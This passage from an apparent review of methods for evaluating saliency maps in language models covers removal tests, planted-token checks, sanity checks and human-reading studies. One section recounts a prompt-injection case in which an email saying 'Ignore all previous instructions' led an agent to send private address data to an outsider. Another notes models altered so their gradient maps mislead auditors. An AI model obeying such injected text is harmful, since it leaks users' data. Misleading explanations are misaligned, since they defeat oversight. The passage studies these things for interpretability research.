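| Method B | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.3 |

Both methods rank the words identically. But in the sufficiency test, method A keeps two words on average and method B keeps 1.2, so the output with method A will usually stay closer to the original. In the comprehensiveness test, method A removes more words, which will usually change the output more. Method A will therefore usually score better on both tests, even though it gives no better information about which words matter most.

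Huang and Chan address this problem by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that their average reaches a fixed target. With a target of 0.3, squaring method A's scores turns them into method B's, and the apparent difference disappears. The test repeats the comparison for targets between 0 and 1. With Llama and Mistral models, their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was clearly best on sufficiency.

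They also ran a version that keeps the model's attention weights fixed at their values for the full text. Normally, removing a word also redirects attention to other words, so the change in output combines both effects. Fixing the weights isolates the effect of losing the word's content. Both versions replace removed words with zero vectors, so controlling the amount of text does not make the altered input any more familiar to the model.

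Another way to avoid unfamiliar text is to fill the gap with every token that could occupy it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use this to score words:

score = log[*P*(response given the prompt) / *P*(response given the prompt with the token unknown)].

To calculate the second probability, they average over all possible tokens, weighting each by its probability of appearing at that position. Suppose a model answers "negative" with a probability of 0.97 if the word is "awful" and 0.05 if it is "great", and no other word is possible. If the two words are equally likely, the average is 0.51 and "awful" scores 0.64. If the rest of the sentence makes "awful" 80% likely, the average is 0.79 and the score drops to 0.21. The method therefore gives a low score to a word that the context makes predictable, even if it strongly affects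 the answer. Shilpika and colleagues have tried it on eight models, but with only seven prompts.

### Comparing a map with random words

*ICE* compares the words each map highlights with random selections of words, without changing the model. Cutting a text down to a few words may damage it, but the damage should affect the random selections too, so a map that identifies important words should still do better than most of them.

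The study keeps the 20% of tokens with the highest scores and calculates how much of the prediction they preserve:

share retained = [*f*(kept words) − *f*(empty text)] / [*f*(full text) − *f*(empty text)].

This is a form of sufficiency in which higher is better. In the study's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive. An attention map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive", and those two words alone score 0.72. An empty text scores 0.50, so the two words retain 0.22 of the 0.28 above that baseline, or 79%. The researchers repeat the calculation with 50 random selections of the same size. If the map's words retain more of the prediction than 46 of the random selections do, the map has a win rate of 92%.

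The researchers can replace the other words instead of deleting them, using tokens from other texts in the dataset and excluding tokens that indicate a label. The example becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61. The same two words now retain 0.11/0.28, or 39%, and the win rate falls to 68%.

The researchers applied the test to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models judged short film-review sentences and full IMDB reviews, decided how two sentences are related, and identified the topic of a news article. The researchers used 500 examples from each dataset and tested both attention and gradient maps, for a total of 56 combinations of model, dataset and map type.

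When the researchers deleted the other words, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations, so the maps did worse than random words. Fourteen of the 18 were gradient maps. In several examples from Llama 3.1, the gradients gave the highest score to the "a" at the start of a sentence and little or none to words such as "gorgeous". Some of the 18 win rates are too close to 50% to mean much, but nine were below 45%. The lowest was 29.5%, for GPT-2's gradient maps of sentence pairs.

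The study treats a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Changing from deletion to replacement moved the result across this threshold in five of the 28 combinations with attention maps. The table lists these five and, in the last row, a case in which the two versions agreed:

| Model and task | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
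| GPT-2, short film-review sentences | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek, short film-review sentences | 62.2% | 53.9% |
| LFM2, news topics | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Llama 3.2's attention maps appeared faithful when tested by deleting words, but worse than chance when tested by replacing them. Neither test is clearly better. Deleting 80% of a long review leaves very unnatural text, which may be why most models had higher win rates on IMDB with replacement. But replacement also produces unnatural text, such as "gorgeous a seductive an", and the inserted words can add signals of their own. The study recommends reporting both results and treating a large gap between them as uncertainty about the map.

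The random comparison often leads to a different verdict than raw scores alone. In a further experiment, the researchers removed steps from the written reasoning of larger models and calculated comprehensiveness and win rates. The two measures led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of these, comprehensiveness was high but the win rate gave no evidence of faithfulness, because removing almost any steps changed the answer.

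The study also compared the maps with words that people had marked as the reasons for the correct label in sentence pairs. For three models, the overlap between the map and the marked words barely correlated with the win rate (less than 0.04 in either direction). With 351 to 493 examples per comparison, the study could have missed a correlation smaller than about 0.14, but a strong link is unlikely. At least on this task, then, picking maps that highlight the words a person would choose is a poor way to find faithful ones.

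Some of the results may reflect the models or the prompts more than the maps. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 31% of the sentence pairs correctly, about what it would get by guessing among three labels, so its predictions may have had little to do with the meaning of any word. When the prompt for film-review sentences was reworded, the win rate of GPT-2's attention maps varied from 43.4% to 72.7%, a wider range than most changes of removal method produced.

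The attention maps averaged the weights over all layers and heads, which can hide the most informative heads. The researchers left integrated gradients out of the tests on the larger models because it needed too much memory, so the poor results for gradient maps may not apply to it. The test also measures only how the output responds to altered text. A map with a high win rate highlights words that preserve the prediction, but the model may have combined those words differently when it processed the whole sentence.

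## Testing maps against known answers and against each other

Removal tests rely on damaged text, and the tester does not know in advance which words a correct map would highlight. Some researchers avoid both problems by building cases where they know, or can reasonably assume, the right answer. Others compare two maps that should differ or two that should match.

### Mixed documents and distant subjects

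In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled sentences from different texts and joined them ten at a time. Each sentence stayed intact, but the resulting document made no sense. In one experiment, the sentences came from posts to 20 online newsgroups, and a network had to name the topic of each document. If it answered "electronics", the word with the highest score in the saliency map should be in a sentence from an electronics post.

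The team preferred this to asking people which words mattered. The surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network could easily learn to treat it as a sign of the topic. One map highlighted it, but the person who marked the relevant words in that post left it out.

The other test used grammar. A network read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the subject is "link", so a map of the prediction "singular" should score "link" highest. The table shows how often the top word was right. The last column covers only correct predictions:

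| Method | Mixed posts, LSTM | Mixed posts, convolutional network | Subject of the verb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 25% | 79% | 63% |
| Gradient×input | 59% | 89% | 73% |
| Integrated gradients | 60% | 89% | 78% |
| Leave-one-out | 54% | 82% | 79% |
| LRP | 79% | 89% | 86% |
| DeepLIFT | 78% | 89% | 85% |
| LIMSSE | 83% | 89% | 67% |
| Random word | 22% | 21% | 27% |

LIMSSE, the team's own version of LIME, fits a weighted sum to the network's scores for 3,000 extracts of one to six words. This worked well for topics, which short phrases often reveal. It worked badly for verbs, because a short extract seldom shows how a distant subject relates to the verb, and the map highlighted any noun of the right grammatical number. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have been right 66% of the time, about as often as LIMSSE or the gradient norm.

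On the mixed posts, leave-one-out rose from 54% to 77% with the LSTM when the team deleted seven neighbouring words at a time instead of one. A post about electronics usually contains several words on the subject, so deleting one of them may change little.

A single miss proves little in either test. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", "few" is a reasonable clue that the verb is plural even though the subject is "events". Poerner and colleagues accept that these exceptions make the absolute percentages unreliable but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. On the mixed posts with the LSTM, the gradient norm was right 25% of the time and LRP 79%, a gap that is hard to attribute to a few odd sentences.

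### Agreement in language models

In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) applied the grammar test to larger models that predict the next word. They first had to separate grammar from meaning, because after "At the polling station people", a model may predict "vote" partly because "people" is plural and partly because people vote at polling stations. So they replaced each model's last layer with one trained to predict only the number of a verb or the gender of a pronoun.

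They also tested maps of wrong predictions. If the model correctly predicts a singular verb, some singular noun should score higher than every plural noun. If it wrongly predicts a plural verb, a plural noun should come out on top, since that is presumably what misled the model. The table shows how often the maps passed on newspaper sentences (verbs) and on documents of several hundred words (pronouns):

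| Method | LSTM, verbs | LSTM, pronouns | Transformer, verbs | Transformer, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 45% | 29% | 55% | 67% |
| SmoothGrad | 78% | 80% | 84% | 96% |
| Integrated gradients | 82% | 59% | 73% | 83% |

The more elaborate methods clearly performed better here. SmoothGrad used 30 noisy copies of each text, and integrated gradients used 100 steps. The transformer's lead on pronouns may come from its attention mechanism, which connects distant words directly. In an LSTM, gradients have to pass back through every word in between, and Ding and Koehn suspect that they fade on the way.

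Ding and Koehn describe this as a test of plausibility, because it assumes the model follows the grammar people would use. In one case, a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three maps gave the highest score to a singular noun that was not the subject. The maps may have been wrong, or the model may have got the right answer from the wrong noun. The maps still pass this test, because any singular noun is accepted, but they would fail the stricter test by Poerner and colleagues.

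### Planted words

Researchers can be surer of what a model uses if they add the clue to the text themselves. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial tokens into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and set each copy's label according to its tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a second version, the token counted only if another marker was present. In a third, both tokens appeared and their order determined the label. The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger.

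The team then checked that the models had learned the trick. On test texts that all contained planted tokens, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. Nothing else in these texts could reliably predict the label, so a good map should rank the planted tokens at the top. These are the shares of planted tokens that each method ranked there for IMDB reviews:

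| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token and marker | BERT, order | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token and marker | LSTM, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 99% | 87% | 96% | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Average of the gradient | 41% | 38% | 41% | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Gradient×input | 59% | 35% | 50% | 100% | 35% | 81% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 62% | 61% | 100% | 71% | 79% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 99% | 77% | 71% | 100% | 66% | 80% |

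With the LSTM, four of the five methods found the single token every time, so that test alone gave no reason to prefer any of the four. When the token needed a marker, their scores ranged from 35% to 71%. A score of 50% on a two-token clue can mean that a method consistently finds one token and ranks the other low.

For BERT, the gradient norm was the best method on nearly every combination of dataset and clue, although it needs only one backward pass. The same gradients were almost useless when averaged, because positive and negative values cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, found planted words in short film reviews only 12–13% of the time.

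Extra computation often made little difference. Raising the number of steps in integrated gradients from 100 to 1,000 hardly changed the results, though the choice of baseline mattered a great deal for BERT. LIME did better with 1,000 altered texts than with 100, but 3,000 added little.

Failing this test is stronger evidence against a map than failing the grammar test, because the team had verified that the models used the clue. But the results come from a single training run of each model. A token that fully determines the label is also much easier to find than most real clues, so a method that passes might still miss a weak bias spread over many words.

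### What made an agent act

The same question arises on a larger scale with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools and stored notes. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence that led an agent to its final action. In one case, a user asked an agent to read an email about a project. The email contained "Ignore all previous instructions", followed by a request for private address data, and the agent sent the data to an outsider.

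Their method has two stages. It reveals the record of the task one step at a time and notes where the final action suddenly becomes more probable. Within the steps that raised the probability most, it scores each sentence:

score = (fall in log-probability when the sentence is removed) + (log-probability with the sentence alone − log-probability with the full record so far).

The second part helps with redundant evidence. If the two-synonym model's score is used in place of the log-probability, removing "awful" changes nothing and "awful" alone scores the same as the full review, so its total is 0. Removing an irrelevant word also changes nothing, but that word alone scores 0 instead of 1, so its total is −1. Leave-one-out would give both words a score of 0.

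Five people marked the sentences most likely to have caused each action, and the team kept only those that all five had chosen. These are the shares of cases in which each method ranked a marked sentence first or among its top three:

| Method | First | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| Removal plus sentence alone | 94% | 100% |
| Leave-one-out | 81% | 94% |
| ContextCite | 81% | 94% |

The study covered only eight task records, all produced by one Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so the lead over leave-one-out amounts to a single record. All the methods searched only the steps that the first stage had selected, which made their task easier. Since people supplied the answers, the test measures agreement with human judgement. The team also tried gradient maps, but computing them on the longer records took more memory than was available.

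### Resetting the model

Another kind of test doesn't need a correct map. If a map reflects what a model learned, erasing that learning should change the map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network trained to recognise photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. They compared the maps at each stage with the original maps.

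Plain gradient maps changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it passes them back through the network, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained model. Such maps can look convincing because the outline of a bird, for example, tends to fall where a person would expect the important part of the picture to be.

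In the gradient×input and integrated gradients maps, the bird remained visible after many layers had been reset, because both methods multiply by the pixels. But the signs of the scores became random almost at once, which a viewer could easily have missed. As a result, the rank correlation between the old and new scores dropped to zero when the team kept the signs.

In a related test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Again, plain gradients changed, but the multiplied maps still showed the object's shape.

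A method that fails the reset test cannot show what a model has learned. Passing proves much less, since a program that coloured words at random would also pass. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* has also drawn criticism for its choice of pictures, because when a picture contains a single object, even a good map of a trained network might resemble a map of an untrained one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and looked different for a random one.

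### Does the reset test carry over to text?

Two 2021 studies of text models reached seemingly opposite conclusions. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested BERT and three similar models on four datasets. They reset only the small classifier on top of each model and kept the pretrained layers below. They compared the highest-scoring 25% of tokens before and after the reset, measuring overlap as the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in either. If two maps each pick five words and agree on four, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

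For comparison, they trained each model twice from different random starting values for the classifier. These are the average overlaps:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and reset model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

By this measure, a trained model's gradient norm map was as similar to a reset model's map as to another trained model's. Only Kernel SHAP showed a clear difference between the two comparisons.

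Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, reset BERT layer by layer from the top and found that integrated gradients maps changed immediately, with typical similarity to the original map falling close to zero. They concluded that results for images do not transfer directly to text. Multiplying by pixels leaves a visible picture, but for text the software sums the products across all the numbers in an embedding, which largely cancels out any such pattern.

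The two studies probably got different results because they treated signs differently. Zafar and colleagues reduced each word's list of numbers to its vector length, which is never negative, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues kept positive and negative scores apart. A random classifier on top of BERT can reverse the direction in which "fantastic" pushes the output, but the pretrained layers may still make the output respond strongly to that word. The length would then stay high while the signed score changed. The image experiments showed the same contrast. The evidence for signed maps is thin, though, because Kokhlikyan and colleagues examined only about ten sentences.

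Scoring whole sentences instead of words may also help. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated both comparisons with SHAP. In 10 of 12 cases, the maps of trained and untrained models overlapped less for sentences than for words. This advantage did not appear with integrated gradients.

Zafar and colleagues also ran a removal test on the reset models. Every method found words whose removal changed the prediction faster than random deletion did. The researchers count this as a failure, but a map can correctly identify the words that sway an untrained model. Still, a removal score above the random level does not prove that a map reflects anything learned in training.

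### Changes that should not matter

Some changes should leave a saliency map unchanged. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel value in the images given to a network that recognised handwritten digits. They adjusted the constants in the network's first layer so that it gave exactly the same outputs as before.

The formula 3*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, shows what can happen. Suppose someone records *a* on a scale that reads 1 higher, so that it becomes 1.1, and changes the formula to 3*a* + *b* − 3. The output is still 2.3:

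| | Gradient for *a* | Gradient for *b* | Gradient×input for *a* | Gradient×input for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Shifted scale | 3 | 1 | 3.3 | 2 |

The gradients stay the same, but gradient×input now ranks *a* first. In the digit experiment, plain gradients also passed, while gradient×input, LRP and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros all failed. Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, because that image shifted along with the others. Kindermans and colleagues could make an unrelated pattern of checked boxes appear in the maps by using a specially designed shift.

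These failures show that the scores depend on what counts as zero, which is chosen by whoever prepared the data. The same problem arises with word embeddings. A developer could add the same vector to every embedding in an LSTM classifier and correct for it in the next layer. Every prediction would stay the same, but gradient×input could rank the words differently. Integrated gradients avoids this problem if the baseline is the embedding of a real token, because that embedding would shift too.

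For text, Ding and Koehn tried a more natural change. They replaced nouns with others of the same gender, turning "The nun bought the son a gift because" into "The woman bought the boy a gift because". If the model predicts "she" both times, the map should presumably keep the same pattern. The average correlation between the two maps, for sentences of this kind with a feminine prediction, was:

| Method | LSTM | Quasi-recurrent network | Transformer |
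|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

SmoothGrad was the most stable method for the transformer and by far the least stable for the quasi-recurrent network, a faster relative of the LSTM. Ding and Koehn also trained smaller models to imitate the originals and compared each one's maps with those of its original. The correlations were usually lower still. But a low correlation does not prove that a map is wrong. A model might treat "nun" as stronger evidence of gender than "woman", and a model with fewer layers might reach the same prediction differently.

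Developers can also mislead people with saliency maps on purpose. Sarpong and Commey note that manipulation can produce arbitrary maps while barely changing the prediction. Wang and colleagues (2020) altered language models so that their gradient maps were misleading but their predictions stayed much the same. As with deceptive attention weights, an auditor therefore cannot clear a model based on its map alone.

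### When methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some people see disagreement between maps as error, because users consult every method to learn which words mattered, and if two maps give opposite answers, at least one must be misleading. Sarpong and Commey argue instead that it usually makes little sense to ask which map is correct, because each method defines importance through its own choices of baseline, path or altered texts. In the formula 3*a* + *b*, the gradient ranks *a* first, while gradient×input ranks *b* first if *b* is large enough, and neither ranking is wrong. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They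 recommend that researchers report the choices behind a map along with the map itself.

This explains some disagreements but does not justify all of them. A developer may want to know whether a planted token decides the label. That question has a definite answer, and the test by Bastings and colleagues shows that some methods are poor tools for answering it, even if they are correct by their own definitions.

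Agreement between methods can also give users false confidence, because both methods can be wrong. In the planted-word experiments on BERT, gradient×input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had identical scores on all nine combinations of dataset and clue. When the clue was a single token in short film reviews, both methods found it only 29% of the time.

### Where simple methods win

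Studies recommend different methods as best, partly because they use different standards, several of which Bastings and colleagues list. Atanasova and colleagues (2020) compared maps with a model's internal representations, while others used human reasoning or changes in probability.

The gradient norm is the clearest example. It was among the worst methods in Poerner and colleagues' experiments, and Ding and Koehn dropped it after a preliminary trial. But it was the best at finding planted words in BERT, ahead of LIME with 3,000 altered texts. Zafar and colleagues also found that it usually beat the product of gradient and input in removal tests on BERT-type classifiers.

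The type of model is part of the explanation. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its result to the previous one instead of replacing it. The task probably matters too. In the grammar test, a plural noun may count strongly against the prediction "singular", and the gradient norm cannot distinguish this from strong support because it has no sign. When a token is planted, there is usually no such opposing word. The gradient norm is therefore a sensible first choice for finding a decisive word in a BERT classifier, but a poor one when some words support the prediction and others oppose it.

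Plain deletion, or leave-one-out, also did better than input marginalisation in *Double Trouble* (2021). Input marginalisation replaces a word with likely alternatives from a language model and averages the results. When the researchers reset the last layer of BERT classifiers, the leave-one-out scores switched between positive and negative more often, so they depended more on what the classifier had learned. The replacement words keep the text natural, but they may also restore the missing word's meaning and hide its effect.

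*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar result for a model's internal features instead of its words. It scored 116 features found by a sparse autoencoder, then adjusted each one while the model ran and measured the effect. With a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the size of the effect modestly (a correlation of 0.26) but not its direction (−0.05). The classifier's own weights, which require no attribution method, predicted the direction with a correlation of 0.41.

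## What people understand from a word heat map

A saliency map with accurate scores can still mislead readers, because they have to judge each word's importance from its colour. Many readers also want to use the map to do things like predict how the model will label another text. Researchers have tested people on both tasks.

### Reading the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 sentences from English reviews to each of 50 crowdworkers. The team shaded the words red at random strengths but presented the shading as each word's importance to a model that judges sentiment. The workers rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. Because the shading was random, long words were no redder than short ones on average, so any tendency to rate long words higher had to come from the reader.

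A statistical analysis of the 7,500 ratings estimated the effect of each factor, adjusting for people who consistently rated high or low. Colour had the largest effect, shifting ratings by about ten units on the analysis's underlying scale, which is not the 1 to 7 rating scale. Word length shifted them by up to about one unit. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell.

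The team repeated the study with 25 German speakers (3,750 ratings), who believed that the model was checking facts. A third study, with 60 English speakers, used integrated gradients scores for a real sentiment model. These factors had a statistically significant effect:

| Factor | English, random colours | German, random colours | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
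| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |

In German, a word in all capitals scored 1.9 units higher than a lower-case word, though this estimate is imprecise. A word with an initial capital scored 0.4 units higher than a lower-case word.

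Some participants also relied on their own judgement instead of the map. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they saw no reason why a full stop would matter. This is a problem when people use the maps to look for faults in a model, because they may discount the highlights that reveal a fault, such as a highlighted punctuation mark or actor's name.

### Adjusted colours and bar charts

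Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. The first used the ratings from the original English study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then made those words paler or redder. In three published examples, this removed 84%, 95% and 100% of the predicted bias. The second replaced the colours with bars, separate from the text and on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so that longer words no longer had larger coloured areas.

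Each of the 60 participants rated 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with bars, giving 9,000 ratings in total. Compared with ordinary colours, bars lowered the ratings by 0.60 units overall and adjusted colours raised them by 1.11. No rating is objectively correct, so neither shift is an error in itself.

With bars, word length no longer had any noticeable effect on the ratings. Adjusted colours stopped the ratings from drifting as people saw more sentences, but introduced a different distortion that depended on word length. Most of the other effects remained with both displays. People still judged each word relative to the rest of the sentence when they saw bars, although the team had expected bars to prevent this. A bar chart is therefore an easy way to correct one bias, but removing a predicted bias, as the adjusted colours did, does not guarantee that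 people will read the map correctly.

### Neighbouring words

The colour of one word also affects how people judge the word next to it. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Sixty-four of them saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores.

With random scores, people tended to rate a moderately coloured word as more important when it followed a strongly coloured word in a common phrase, such as "New York". A strongly coloured neighbour made an unrelated word seem less important by contrast. With SHAP scores, within phrases, the neighbour on the right raised or lowered a word's rating depending on the word's own colour.

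These differences make it hard to correct the colours with a simple rule. Jacovi and colleagues question whether maps should still score single words. Their participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, so the pattern may differ for other readers. The study did reproduce the effect of word length.

### Accepting random highlights

People can also find a justification for a map whose words were highlighted at random. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, gave 56 people ten product and restaurant reviews, each with a RoBERTa classifier's label and five highlighted words. The highlighted words were the five with the highest gradient scores in half the reviews, and random words from outside that top five in the rest. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly supported the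 label.

On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real maps but rejected only 2.41 of the five random ones, so they accepted random highlights about half the time. The labels were probably correct, so some participants may have agreed with the label and paid little attention to the words. Even so, a user's approval is weak evidence that a map is right.

### Predicting the output

If a map helps someone understand a model, that person should get better at predicting its outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses. Half the tests used short excerpts from film reviews, and the other half used tables of personal data from which a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

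In one type of test, students first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, then repeated their own predictions. In the other type, they saw a case with the model's prediction and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation and then with one. The model was wrong in half of the original cases, so students could not do well by relying only on their own judgment of the reviews.

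Without explanations, students correctly predicted the film-review model's output 62.7% of the time. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of 9.6 points. The study found no evidence that LIME helped with text, but a moderate benefit or harm remains possible. Combining LIME with three other kinds of explanation raised accuracy by 3.8 points, with a margin of 11.1. With tabular data, LIME alone raised accuracy by 11.3 points, with a margin of 8.8. LIME may have helped more with tables because they always have the same few columns, while each review contains different words.

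One film review shows how a map can fail to help. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but labelled an edited version containing "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" as negative. LIME's formula for the original had a constant of 0.91 and a weight below 0.04 for each of five words, so no word appeared to matter much. After students had seen an explanation from LIME or another method, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

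Students also rated, out of 7, how well each explanation showed the reason for a prediction. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the share of correct predictions. The ratings were little or no guide to whether an explanation would help.

### Editing a text to change the output

People might learn something useful about a model without being able to predict its output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore also asked participants to edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its label, which was either "genuine" or "fake". People label such reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, while BERT was right 89.8% of the time, so participants had few reliable intuitions of their own.

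In the study, 173 participants each worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, guessing the classifier's label for each review before editing it. They could see the classifier's confidence change as they edited. Their edits could not change the experience the guest described, so they could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not add a complaint about the staff. Participants saw explanations only during practice, after they had guessed.

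Some participants saw LIME or integrated gradients maps of BERT. For others, the team trained a linear classifier to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 hotel reviews. This simple model gives a word the same weight wherever it appears, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of the reviews. One group saw highlights based on its weights. Another also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label. The results for BERT were:

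| Help during practice | Correct guesses | Labels reversed, practice | Labels reversed, test | Fall in confidence, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Linear model's weights | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Linear model's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

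No explanation clearly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped people edit while the map was visible, but the benefit disappeared in the test. LIME helped in neither phase. People did pay attention to it, since 49% of their word substitutions fell on the 20% of words it highlighted most, but these edits did relatively little to reduce BERT's confidence.

The linear model's weights seemed to help in the test too, although the improvement over no help fell just short of statistical significance. Adding the word lists clearly helped. Readers can see the general pattern directly in a list of words, whereas with a map of one review they have to work out which highlights would matter in other reviews.

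The lists were probably more important than the weights. In a parallel experiment, participants tried to change a linear classifier's labels and saw its exact weights during practice. They reversed 36.7% of labels with the weights visible, compared with 8.2% without help, but in the test the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. Even a completely faithful display was hard to learn from, at least within 20 examples.

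The linear imitation was also useful, even though it did not faithfully describe how BERT combined the words in a particular review. This illustrates Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between helping users and being faithful.

### Turning the map into sentences

Describing a map in words can also make it easier to read. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of doing this for integrated gradients maps of BERT.

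The first method uses templates. Software finds words and short phrases with high scores, joins neighbouring ones, and inserts the best into a ready-made sentence. It might write, for instance, "The words 'drags' and 'awful' mattered most for this prediction." The description can leave out part of the map, but the words it names and the importance it gives them come directly from the scores.

For the second method, the team gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, the text with each word's score in brackets and asked for an explanation. They then removed BERT's predicted label and its close synonyms from the explanation so that it would not simply reveal the answer.

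Ten people with a background in computational linguistics used the explanations to guess BERT's label, with the original text in front of them. The texts were 80 film reviews and 120 news articles, and seven people judged each one. They also rated how helpful and how easy to understand the explanations were, from 1 to 7:

| Texts and display | Correct guesses | Helpfulness | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
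| Film reviews, heat map | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 |
| Film reviews, template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 |
| Film reviews, GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 |
| News articles, heat map | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| News articles, template | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| News articles, GPT-3.5 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

Template explanations were faithful to the map but offered little benefit. People found them slightly easier than heat maps for film reviews and slightly harder for news articles, and they rated them less helpful for both. GPT-3.5's explanations received the best ratings throughout, and they improved the guesses for film reviews but not for news articles.

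The higher-rated explanations were less faithful to the scores. In one, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise". In another, it described "group" and "growth" as important although they had some of the lowest scores. It also tended to leave out high-scoring function words such as "the", which look unimportant to a reader. For film reviews, it interpreted negative scores correctly only 72.5% of the time. It often confused a negative score with negative sentiment. The test only compared the sentences with the integrated gradients scores, so any errors in the map itself would add to these.

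Part of the appeal of GPT-3.5's explanations came from information that was not in the map. In 90% of the explanations for news articles, GPT-3.5 used general knowledge to link words to the topic, for example by associating certain terms with business. Such links make a description more coherent, but the map does not show that BERT made them.

Explanations can also do without a heat map. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then instructed a language model to explain its verdicts with the same cues. One explanation included the detail that the reviewer had bought the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations did better than LRP word highlighting on understandability,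 satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

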